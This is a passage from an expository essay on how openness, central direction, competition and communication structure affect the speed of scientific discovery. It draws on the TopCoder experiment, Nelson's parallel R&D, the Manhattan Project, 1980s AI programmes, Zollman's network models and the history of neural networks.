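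Boudreau and Lakhani ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, an online platform for programming competitions, using a problem from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that would take 100,000 genetic sequences and identify the gene segments each had formed from. An automatic test scored every submission on accuracy and speed, and contestants could keep submitting better versions. The contest drew 733 sign-ups from 69 countries, a little under half of them professionals and the rest students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked these people by their past results, then randomly assigned one person from each set of three with similar rankings to each of three groups.

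In the closed group, contestants could see one another's scores but not one another's code. In the open group, everyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as it arrived. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week, then switched to the open rule, and all of its earlier code became visible at the switch.

Each group had $1,000 in prize money a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the people who wrote the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the top five and half to the people whose earlier code the top five said they had used.

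| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced participation. About 19% of the closed group submitted at least one program, compared with 14% of the open group. In a survey that 60% of participants answered, members of the closed group reported working an average of 14 hours and members of the open group 10. If these answers are typical, the closed group spent about 650 hours on the problem in total and the open group about 330.

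The open group nevertheless produced a much better program with about half the work. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 programs each, mostly in the first week. In the idea production function, openness lowered research effort (*R*) but raised research productivity (θ) by more than enough to compensate. However, the benefit went to those near the top, and the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

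To measure variety, three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and every distinct combination counted as a separate approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also had 28% fewer active members, which could by itself explain most of the difference.

Boudreau and Lakhani think copying contributed too. Both groups tried just under 0.6 approaches per active member, although people in a smaller group should overlap less by chance and so each add more approaches to the total. The open group's programs were also more concentrated on a few approaches. By the standard index of concentration, they were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group. Scores in the open group tended to rise together, close behind the leader, while those in the closed group were scattered.

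They also report that every program in the open group used an approach with above-average potential, which suggests that the group's members copied good ideas and not just popular ones. But they measured an approach's potential by the best score anyone achieved with it. The open group could improve its chosen approaches by building on shared code, which would make those approaches look better than the ones it ignored.

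The mixed rule was a fairly good compromise. Compared with the closed group, the mixed group had about 40% of the open group's improvement in the best score, but only about a quarter of its loss in participants and approaches. The mixed group also had the highest median score, perhaps because more people had a working program of their own by the time they could read everyone else's.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tried each rule only once. The 733 contestants were not independent observations, because members of the open group influenced one another, and a single exceptional programmer could have changed any group's best score. Boudreau and Lakhani added the mixed group partly as a check, and on most measures its results fell between those of the other two. They warn that the open group's better performance may not hold elsewhere, but they are more confident that the trade-off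 between incentives and reuse is general.

The prizes make the drop in participation harder to interpret. First prize was $500 a week in the closed group and $250 in the open group, although members of the open group could also win money when others used their code. Some people may have stayed away because the first prize was smaller, not because rivals could read their code. Dividing the same money differently might have kept more of them in the contest.

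### Why openness brought in newcomers in one case and not in another

In most of these cases, people made faster progress on an existing result when they could see it and use it freely. The effect on newcomers was less consistent. Easier access to engineered mice attracted new researchers and led to more varied work, while open code in the programming contest was followed by fewer newcomers and less varied work.

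The difference probably depends on what people were competing for. Two biologists can use the same mouse to study different diseases, and each can publish and get credit. Before the NIH agreements, the cost of access kept some of them out. TopCoder contestants all wanted the highest score on the same test, and none had to pay to enter. If anyone can copy a program and improve it slightly, contestants have less reason to spend a week on a new approach and more reason to wait for somebody else's. The Bell decree resembles the mouse case because small companies could use the patents in their own markets.

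Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that intermediate disclosure best suits problems where people already know which approach works, and that final disclosure best suits problems where a wide search is valuable. Their two-week experiment was too short to show whether an approach that the open group neglected would eventually have overtaken the leading one. That possibility is the main worry in theories of how communication can slow discovery.

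The Human Genome Project shows that people will share unfinished work quickly if their income does not depend on keeping it from rivals. Boudreau and Lakhani note that its laboratories accepted the 24-hour rule in return for stable, guaranteed funding. The laboratories also had little need for new approaches, because they already had methods for sequencing DNA and mostly had to apply them to the rest of the genome.

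## Do large directed projects move faster than many independent groups?

The laboratories of the Human Genome Project shared a goal and a deadline as well as their data. Governments have sometimes gone further and put a whole line of research under one plan and one budget, hoping to get results sooner.

A director can give every group a different task, so that no work is duplicated. A single budget can also buy equipment that no group could afford alone. And if nobody knows which method will work, the director can plan to try several and drop the ones that fail.

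The main argument against central direction is that it replaces many judgements about what is promising with one. If that judgement is wrong, it can mislead a whole field. Independent groups waste effort on the same ideas, but they also disagree with one another, and a group that is wrong loses only its own budget. Polanyi predicted that central direction would bring science to a halt partly for this reason.

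### Nelson's case for parallel routes

Suppose there are three ways to reach a goal, each with a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one works is 66%. With five ways, it would be 83%.

The economist Richard Nelson developed this idea at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and published it in 1961. His example was a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, compared Nelson's parallel prototypes with a strategy Nelson had left out: building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good design. The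 table gives the results under Nelson's assumptions.

| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one at a time | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

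Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Beyond two, extra speed costs money. Building three at once saves about 19 months compared with building up to three in turn, but costs $10.4 million more. That is worthwhile if having the aircraft a month earlier is worth more than about $540,000.

Trying several routes in parallel makes most sense when the result is urgent and each route is likely to fail. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, added that early tests should be cheap compared with the whole project. Scherer found that trying routes one at a time makes more sense when each attempt teaches something useful for the next.

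The 66% figure also depends on the routes being independent. Suppose all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each route has a 60% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 47%. Adding more routes that rely on the same assumption could not raise that chance above 50%.

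Nelson's argument supports variety, which central direction may or may not provide. He himself thought it a reason to be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". A director can choose different routes, while independent groups may all choose the same one. But when the same few people choose the routes, those routes are more likely to share a mistaken assumption.

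### The Manhattan Project and other wartime research

The best-known example of parallel routes is the American effort to build an atomic bomb. It began under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a wartime agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, which paid universities and companies to do military research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the bomb effort dealt with its hardest problem, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb.

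In May 1942 the American atomic bomb programme had five candidate methods for making bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, gaseous diffusion or electromagnets. Two made plutonium in reactors, one with graphite and one with heavy water. The programme's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any of them worked, because they feared that Germany was ahead. Scherer puts the expected cost at about $100 million for each method.

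The project had abandoned the centrifuge by the spring of 1943, and it dropped heavy water soon after. Gross and Sampat count three remaining methods, while Scherer says four continued into production. The experts could not have predicted which methods would succeed. According to Scherer, the experts' ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge one of the two best, but less than a year later the government cancelled its production plant. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from both gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation.

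The project had three advantages that many research programmes lack. Everyone agreed on what a bomb had to do. Physicists knew what material it needed and could suggest several ways of making it. Engineers could measure their success by weighing the material they had produced. In December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but its reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The project's leaders therefore knew how far they had to go, and that the remaining problem was mostly scale.

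The atomic bomb is weak evidence for putting exploratory research under one command. OSRD spread the early research over nearly 50 contractors, and handed its work to the Army's Manhattan Project in May 1943, when scientists understood the basic science and pilot plants were running. The bomb is also a single case, and nobody knows how long the same scientists would have taken with the same money and a looser organisation.

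OSRD organised its other programmes differently. It concentrated radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers improved one design after another, but spread malaria research widely. Scientists in the malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals. One result was chloroquine, which came too late for the war but became an important treatment afterwards. During the war, the army used atabrine, which already existed.

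OSRD backed two ways of making penicillin, growing it in mould and synthesising it chemically. Some scientists promised synthetic penicillin within months but did not deliver it during the war. Mould-based production rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. Work on the synthetic route may have delayed mould-based production, because companies hesitated to build factories that a chemical process could make obsolete. Nelson's calculation assumes that work on one route does not slow the others, so it leaves out any such delay.

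In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat measured how the wartime contracts affected American invention. They used records of more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, to compare clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. Clusters with and without OSRD research had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. This growth did not depend on later government money, and new companies accounted for part of it.

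The result is good evidence that a large burst of research can speed up invention for decades, at least in the places and technologies that receive it. It is weaker evidence about central direction, because OSRD supplied money, new laboratories and coordination at the same time, and the data cannot separate their effects. Some of the growth may also have displaced invention in other counties, although American patenting in these technologies also grew faster than foreign patenting.

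### Three government programmes for AI in the 1980s

In 1982 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, believed logical inference from stored knowledge would be the core of future computing. It chose *logic programming*, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It planned to speed this up by running many processors at once.

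The project alarmed other governments. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* describes an intense reaction in the United States, where the Defense Department started its own programme, Strategic Computing. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which paid companies and universities to work together. All three governments spent much of their AI money on systems that reason with knowledge that people have written down. In the United States and Britain these were often *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

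| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and years | Japan, 1982–1992 | United States, 1983–1993 | Britain, 1983–1988 |
| Budget | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | About $1 billion | About £350 million, including industry's share |
| Aim | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Machine intelligence for military use, including a driverless vehicle and an assistant for pilots | A more competitive computing industry |
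| Main results | Parallel computers and advances in logic programming, but no commercial success | Advances in parallel computing and robotics, but no general machine intelligence | Trained researchers and closer links between universities and companies, but few successful products |

The Japanese figure comes from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), which also reports that the project employed about 100 young engineers. The American total comes from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of Strategic Computing.

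The Fifth Generation project was carefully planned and open about its results. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a three-stage plan in which the details and budget of each stage depended on what the last one had achieved. American computer scientists told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the Japanese published all their results. One person quoted there was less impressed with the hardware, because the project had first promised a machine with 1,000 parallel processors and was showing one with 64. By the end, ICOT had built several parallel computers. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world.

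But few people needed a machine of that kind. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of relying on rules that people have written, later became the leading approach to AI. ICOT could use the review at the end of each stage to check whether its computers were making logical inferences faster, a target the project had chosen for itself, but not whether faster inference was the way to build intelligent machines. The three national programmes shared much the same assumption, so they were closer to the 47% example than to the 66% one, even though they might look like three parallel routes to AI.

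Central direction was not to blame for all of this. Many private companies also lost money on expert systems in the same years. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, so a less centralised research system would probably not have produced modern AI by 1992 either. Strategic Computing also left some room for other ideas. It helped pay for research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van in the late 1980s. The programmes are evidence that a large budget and a good plan cannot make up for a missing theory, and weaker evidence that independent groups would have done better.

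### Do large teams produce less original work?

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compared teams of different sizes across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams scored higher on the disruption index, the citation measure that Park and his co-authors later used, while large teams mostly developed existing ideas. James Evans said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should therefore act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts.

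*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) argues that the result is mostly an artefact. Large teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that someone who cites the paper will also cite something on the list, which lowers the paper's disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also devised a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. On this index, too, disruption increased with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

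Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu also co-wrote the 2019 paper. The three argue that the new index makes almost every paper look disruptive, because it gives little-cited references as much weight as highly cited ones. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 of the paper's 1,000 citers can also have cited that reference, so the score for the pair must be at least 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. A long list of little-cited references therefore raises a paper's average score even if the paper wasn't disruptive.

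One of their examples is a Nobel-winning experiment from 1995 that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had done so in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original index, which marks it as a development of earlier work, and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

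Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the most strongly developmental 5%. This supports the claim that large teams develop ideas, but it does not directly show that small teams disrupt more. Huang and Xie concede that deleting references changes more than the length of the list, so their first test does not isolate the effect of length.

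Team size may barely affect how disruptive research is. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), controlled for changes in citation habits and found that the index rose slightly with team size, by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25 people. Team size is also a poor measure of central direction, because a directed project can consist of many small teams, as OSRD's did, and a large team can work independently.

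### Races between independent groups

Competition can make independent groups faster, but some of the speed comes from less careful work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question because a public database records when each project started and finished, and there are standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

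According to Kellogg Insight (2025), protein-structure projects that finish second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

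To check whether the promising proteins were just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which the government funds to map many kinds of protein and which care less about publishing first. Both the hurry and the loss of quality were weaker in these groups. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who believed that a project was highly competitive said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

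Other researchers later redid many of the poor structures, which eventually restored most of the lost quality. But improving a structure nearly always requires a completely new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The race saved two months for people who needed only a rough structure, but it may have saved no time for those who needed an accurate one, because they had to wait for the second experiment. The publicly funded groups show that direction can remove the pressure to rush, although they also worked somewhat more slowly.

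The genome race was different, because Celera could spur on the public laboratories without threatening their funding.

### Proposals for a merged AI project

Most proposals for a large directed AI project take either CERN or the Manhattan Project as their model. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, where many countries share the cost of machines that none would build alone. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" argue that Europe's researchers are too scattered to afford the computing power that leading companies use, and would make faster progress if they shared it.

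That is a strong argument that the project would speed up European research, but a weaker one that it would speed up AI as a whole, since it might spend years catching up with methods that companies already have. Critics also doubt the comparison with CERN, because particle physicists agree on which machine they need, while AI researchers disagree about what to build. The Commission began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025, but it is meant to help scientists use AI in their own fields, not to build a rival to the leading models. Its goals are therefore modest enough to measure one by one, but it has no single target of the kind that CERN's physicists can design a machine around.

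In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a project with funding on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes could bring forward the largest training runs by about two years. They estimated only how soon someone could assemble the computing power, not how much sooner AGI would follow.

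Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), mainly because they expected it to provoke China into racing or sabotage. When President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission joins government supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI, but it leaves the race to build AGI to private companies.

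A crash programme for AGI would have only some of the advantages that the bomb's designers had. Developers know from experience that larger training runs usually produce better models, which is a better guide than the Fifth Generation's planners had for logic programming. But they have no theory that predicts whether this will lead to AGI, or how much computing power it would take. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, so the director could not say how much work remained, whereas the bomb's leaders could after the first chain reaction. Test scores can measure progress, but only on the abilities that someone has thought to test.

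A third proposal is to merge the leading Western companies into one project. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would bring the companies together before the end of the decade. A merged project could combine their chips in one training run and stop them from rediscovering one another's methods. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argued against a single Western project later that year. They were unsure how it would affect speed, because the companies would pool their resources but lose the pressure to compete. Their main objection was that a single project would concentrate too much power.

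In October 2026, competing companies were still developing the most capable American models separately. A merger would give them a larger budget, but not a better theory of how to reach AGI or a clearer definition of it. On Nelson's reasoning, its effect on speed would depend on how different the companies' methods are. If the methods are nearly the same, a merger would save much duplicated work and lose little variety. If they differ in ways that matter, the merged project would have to keep pursuing several of them, even when its leaders were convinced that one was best.

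## When does more communication slow discovery down?

Independent groups can end all work on a method if they all hear one discouraging result and act on it, just as a director can by cutting the method's funding. Economists and philosophers call it early convergence when a field settles on one approach before properly testing the others. Such convergence is the main reason to think that researchers could make more discoveries if they communicated less.

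### A worked example

Suppose an established method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. One laboratory tries the new method ten times. It has a 17% chance of getting four successes or fewer, which would make the new method look worse than the old one. If every other laboratory hears about that result before trying the new method, and gives up on it, the field loses the better method.

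Now suppose five laboratories each try the new method ten times before they talk. The chance that all five are so unlucky is about 1 in 8,000, so at least one will almost always have a reason to continue.

The harm comes from stopping the tests early, not from pooling completed ones. If the five laboratories pool their fifty trials, there is a 6% chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half. That risk is higher than 1 in 8,000, because several bad results can outweigh a good one, but much lower than if the first laboratory decides for everyone. With a hundred pooled trials, it falls below 2%.

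If a bad new method looks good at first, laboratories adopt it and tend to discover the problem soon from their own results. But if a good new method looks bad at first, a laboratory that goes back to its old method learns nothing more about the new one, so it may never discover its mistake.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Kevin Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers to illustrate how communication can slow discovery. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Palmer's sample was large, but his staining method showed the bacteria poorly, so someone had to use a different test rather than repeat his.

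### Dividing researchers between approaches

In the 1990s the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between a more promising approach and a less promising one. Suppose a field has a hundred researchers. The better approach has a 75% chance of success if all of them work on it, and 70% if only seventy do. The other has a 30% chance if the remaining thirty work on it. If the two chances are independent, splitting the field raises the chance that at least one approach works from 75% to 79%. But if everyone joins the approach most likely to succeed, nobody works on the other, and the chance stays at 75%.

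Kitcher answered that ambition can produce the split. If each successful approach earns a prize that each of its members is equally likely to win, then each of the seventy and each of the thirty has a 1% chance of a prize, so nobody gains by switching. Michael Strevens later made a similar case for the priority rule. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) summarises both philosophers as concluding that science's existing way of giving credit serves it best.

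In this argument, everyone knows the odds. Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to learn the odds from experiments, and how many of one another's results they should see.

### Zollman's network model

Zollman began with an example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. Both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time under Zollman's assumptions. If all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, and nobody tries the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

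His computer simulation repeats this process many times. Each researcher starts with a random belief about the new treatment, then gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better. Researchers see their own results and the results of those they are linked to, then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The simulation ends when everyone has returned to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

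Zollman compared a ring, where each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. Researchers in the ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. A wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everybody, fell between the two on both measures. Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Groups of six chose correctly in 80% to 90% of runs, whatever their network, but the slowest networks took several times as long as the fastest.

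Zollman's model makes the better treatment very hard to identify, because the old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Even an experiment with 1,000 patients gives a misleading result almost half the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulation with many other values. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network chose correctly 99.1% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always chose correctly but took an average of 1,977.

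The advantage was larger when researchers saw fewer patients in each round, because small samples are more likely to give misleadingly poor results by chance. The laboratories in the worked example were at risk of this because they ran only ten trials. If the first laboratory had run 1,000, the chance of fewer than 500 successes would have been less than one in a billion.

Rosenstock and colleagues found no case in this model where the complete network was slower, and none where it was less reliable for an easy problem. They concluded that restricting communication helps only when researchers are few, samples are small and the rival theories perform almost equally well. Even then, they thought it an odd remedy, since it withholds data when good data are scarce. A field could instead demand more evidence before it abandons a theory, or keep some stubborn researchers who go on testing an unpopular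 one.

Stubbornness can also hold a field back. Zollman (2009) found that a community whose members both start with extreme beliefs and see few results may never agree on the truth. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms for keeping a field diverse can delay agreement on a theory that works. A field therefore needs diversity only for a while.

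### Searching for the best of many solutions

Researchers often have to choose among thousands of possible designs rather than between two treatments. Theorists picture this as a landscape in which each point is a design and its height is that design's quality. Anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top if the landscape is smooth and has one hill, but on a rugged landscape people can get stuck at the top of a low hill, where every small step leads down.

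In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a group of people working on a problem with many solutions that no small change could improve, some better than others. Each person copied a linked colleague who had a better solution or, if there was none, tried a small change to their own. When everyone was linked, the group soon settled on the best solution anyone had found early on and stopped improving. When people were linked only to a few neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so others had time to develop different ones, some of them better. The sparse network improved more slowly at first but did better in the long run.

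Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this with people and found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 had 15 rounds to search a map of a desert for hidden oil. Players could see the results of the people they were linked to. Mason and Watts designed the maps to favour exploration, but groups in which information spread quickly still did better. They think the simulations went wrong because real people do not behave like the simulated ones. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, lists this experiment among those in which limiting information helped, which is not what Mason and Watts reported.

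In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results in one simulation by changing how people learn from others. Sparse networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see. Dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution they could see, probably because a lucky find then spreads only after several people have adopted it.

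*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also considers people who use their links to work together. In its model, groups whose members only copied one another often did worse than people working alone. Groups that mainly collaborated did best when everyone was linked, because partners with different ideas found solutions that neither would have found alone. Collaborating for at least one round and copying later combined the benefits of both.

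The best-known experiment in favour of partial connection used a different kind of task. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in groups of six, to mix ingredients into a cure for an imaginary virus. The best cures combined two earlier discoveries that people reached by different routes. In some groups, all six members could always see one another's work. The other groups were split into three pairs, which exchanged members twice. According to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*, 58% of the partially connected groups found the most complex cures, and none of the fully connected groups did.

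That difference is large, but it comes from only 24 groups and a task in which settling on one route ruled out success. Mason and Watts's players did not need to combine anything; a group that found one good oil field could stay there. Derex and Boyd also warn that a group that is too isolated may lose what it has learned, so they expect an intermediate level of contact to work best.

Timing can matter as much as the number of links. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people who constantly saw one another's answers explored too little and found the best solution less often than people working alone, although their average answer was better. People who saw the others' answers only every third round did well on both measures. The mixed group in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest followed a similar schedule, working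 privately for a week before opening its code, but its top score was lower than the open group's.

These studies suggest that more communication can slow discovery when several approaches look about equally good, tests are small or noisy, and people drop their own approach as soon as they see a better score. The risk is greater when the best solution combines ideas from different approaches. If one approach is clearly better, or people keep exploring after they see others' results, more communication helps. A tight deadline also favours communication, because a group that communicates less may not have time to catch up.

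### Sharing information without making the same choice

In most of these models, researchers who see the same results also make the same choice, so the only way to get them to make different choices is to restrict information. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) separates sharing information from making the same choice. Eight people search for a prize in one of sixteen boxes, and each can open one box. Everyone gets a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time. The table shows how the group does under different rules.

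| Rule | Different boxes opened (average) | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each person follows their own clue | 6.2 | 83% |
| They pool the clues, and all open the most likely box | 1 | 38% |
| They pool the clues, then each picks a box, and anyone who finds the prize shares it equally | 2.7 | 60% |
| They pool the clues, and a coordinator assigns the eight most likely boxes | 8 | 86% |
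| They ignore the clues, and a coordinator assigns eight different boxes | 8 | 50% |

Pooling clues nearly doubles the accuracy of a single guess, from 20% to 38%, but eight people who all act on that guess make only one attempt between them. They do worse than a group that ignores its clues and spreads out. The group does best when its members pool their clues but each try a different box. Nakajima therefore proposes that people keep sharing information but try different things.

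The shared-prize row weakens Kitcher's and Strevens's case that seeking credit will spread people out. Under the priority rule, three people who make the same discovery at about the same time each have roughly a one-in-three chance of the credit, which is worth about as much as an equal share. In Nakajima's model, this incentive only partly spreads the searchers out, because they all know which boxes are most likely to hold the prize and cannot see where the others are searching. Rewarding only a person who finds the prize alone would give them a reason to spread out fully, but such a rule would be hard to apply to real discoveries.

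Coordination raises the success rate by only three percentage points when the clues are independent, but it helps more when they come from a common source. If each person has a 50% chance of repeating one shared clue instead of getting their own, the group succeeds 66% of the time when everyone follows the clue they have and 77% of the time when they coordinate. Researchers who read the same papers are probably closer to this case.

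Nakajima, who works at the investment firm Untapped Capital, has not tested the model on a real organisation. The model also ends after one attempt, whereas laboratories that all fail with the favourite can try the next candidate, so choosing alike would usually delay a discovery rather than prevent it. When evidence is plentiful, the problem disappears because the pooled guess is nearly always right.

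### Did AI researchers abandon neural networks too early?

The neglect of neural networks is the most familiar possible case of early convergence in AI. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns by adjusting one layer of connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that these networks could not learn some simple distinctions, such as whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, without impractically large connections. Networks with more layers could in principle represent these distinctions, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that studying them would be fruitless.

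Most AI researchers and their funders in the United States turned to programs that reason with symbols and rules. The book was probably not the only cause. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who later interviewed many of the people involved, found that the field was already moving that way before the book appeared.

A few people carried on, often outside mainstream AI. Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland developed other learning networks. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima designed a many-layered network for recognising images. Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis described a way to train networks with several layers, now called backpropagation. Most researchers learned of it only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on it in 1986.

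Neural networks then became popular again, but fell out of favour in the 1990s as other machine learning methods gave better results on the available data. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a small programme led by Hinton, with members including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. It paid for regular meetings where people who had trouble interesting their colleagues in neural networks could discuss them. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method for training deep networks one layer at a time, which brought new people into the subject. The programme's members had closer links with one another than with the rest of the field. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all worked on neural networks for years before 2004, so they would probably have continued without the programme.

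The rival explanation for the long delay is that computers were too slow. The 2012 model that made neural networks dominant in image recognition trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, which together could do about 3 trillion calculations a second. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could do about 160 million, so it would have needed about 300 years to train the same model at the same efficiency. Nobody had a suitable collection of a million labelled photographs then, either.

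The events after 1986 also fit this explanation. Many people were studying neural networks and knew how to train them, yet the breakthrough in image recognition took another 26 years. The 2012 network did not even use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Lack of attention better explains the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper. If more people had worked on networks in the 1970s, the training method might have spread sooner, and smaller applications, such as LeCun's work on reading handwritten digits in the late 1980s, might have come earlier. Early convergence may therefore have delayed the field by several years, but probably not by the four decades between *Perceptrons* and 2012.

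The example is also biased, because people remember neural networks for having come back, while few remember the approaches that were rightly abandoned. The original mistake was a faulty inference rather than an unlucky experiment. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but people drew the wrong conclusions about networks that the proofs did not cover.

### AI tools and the choice of research topics

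Researchers can also converge because they use the same tools, even if they never discuss their plans. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, an update of their 2024 preprint, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this convergence in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 papers that used AI. They then mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely samples of papers that used AI and samples of other papers were spread.

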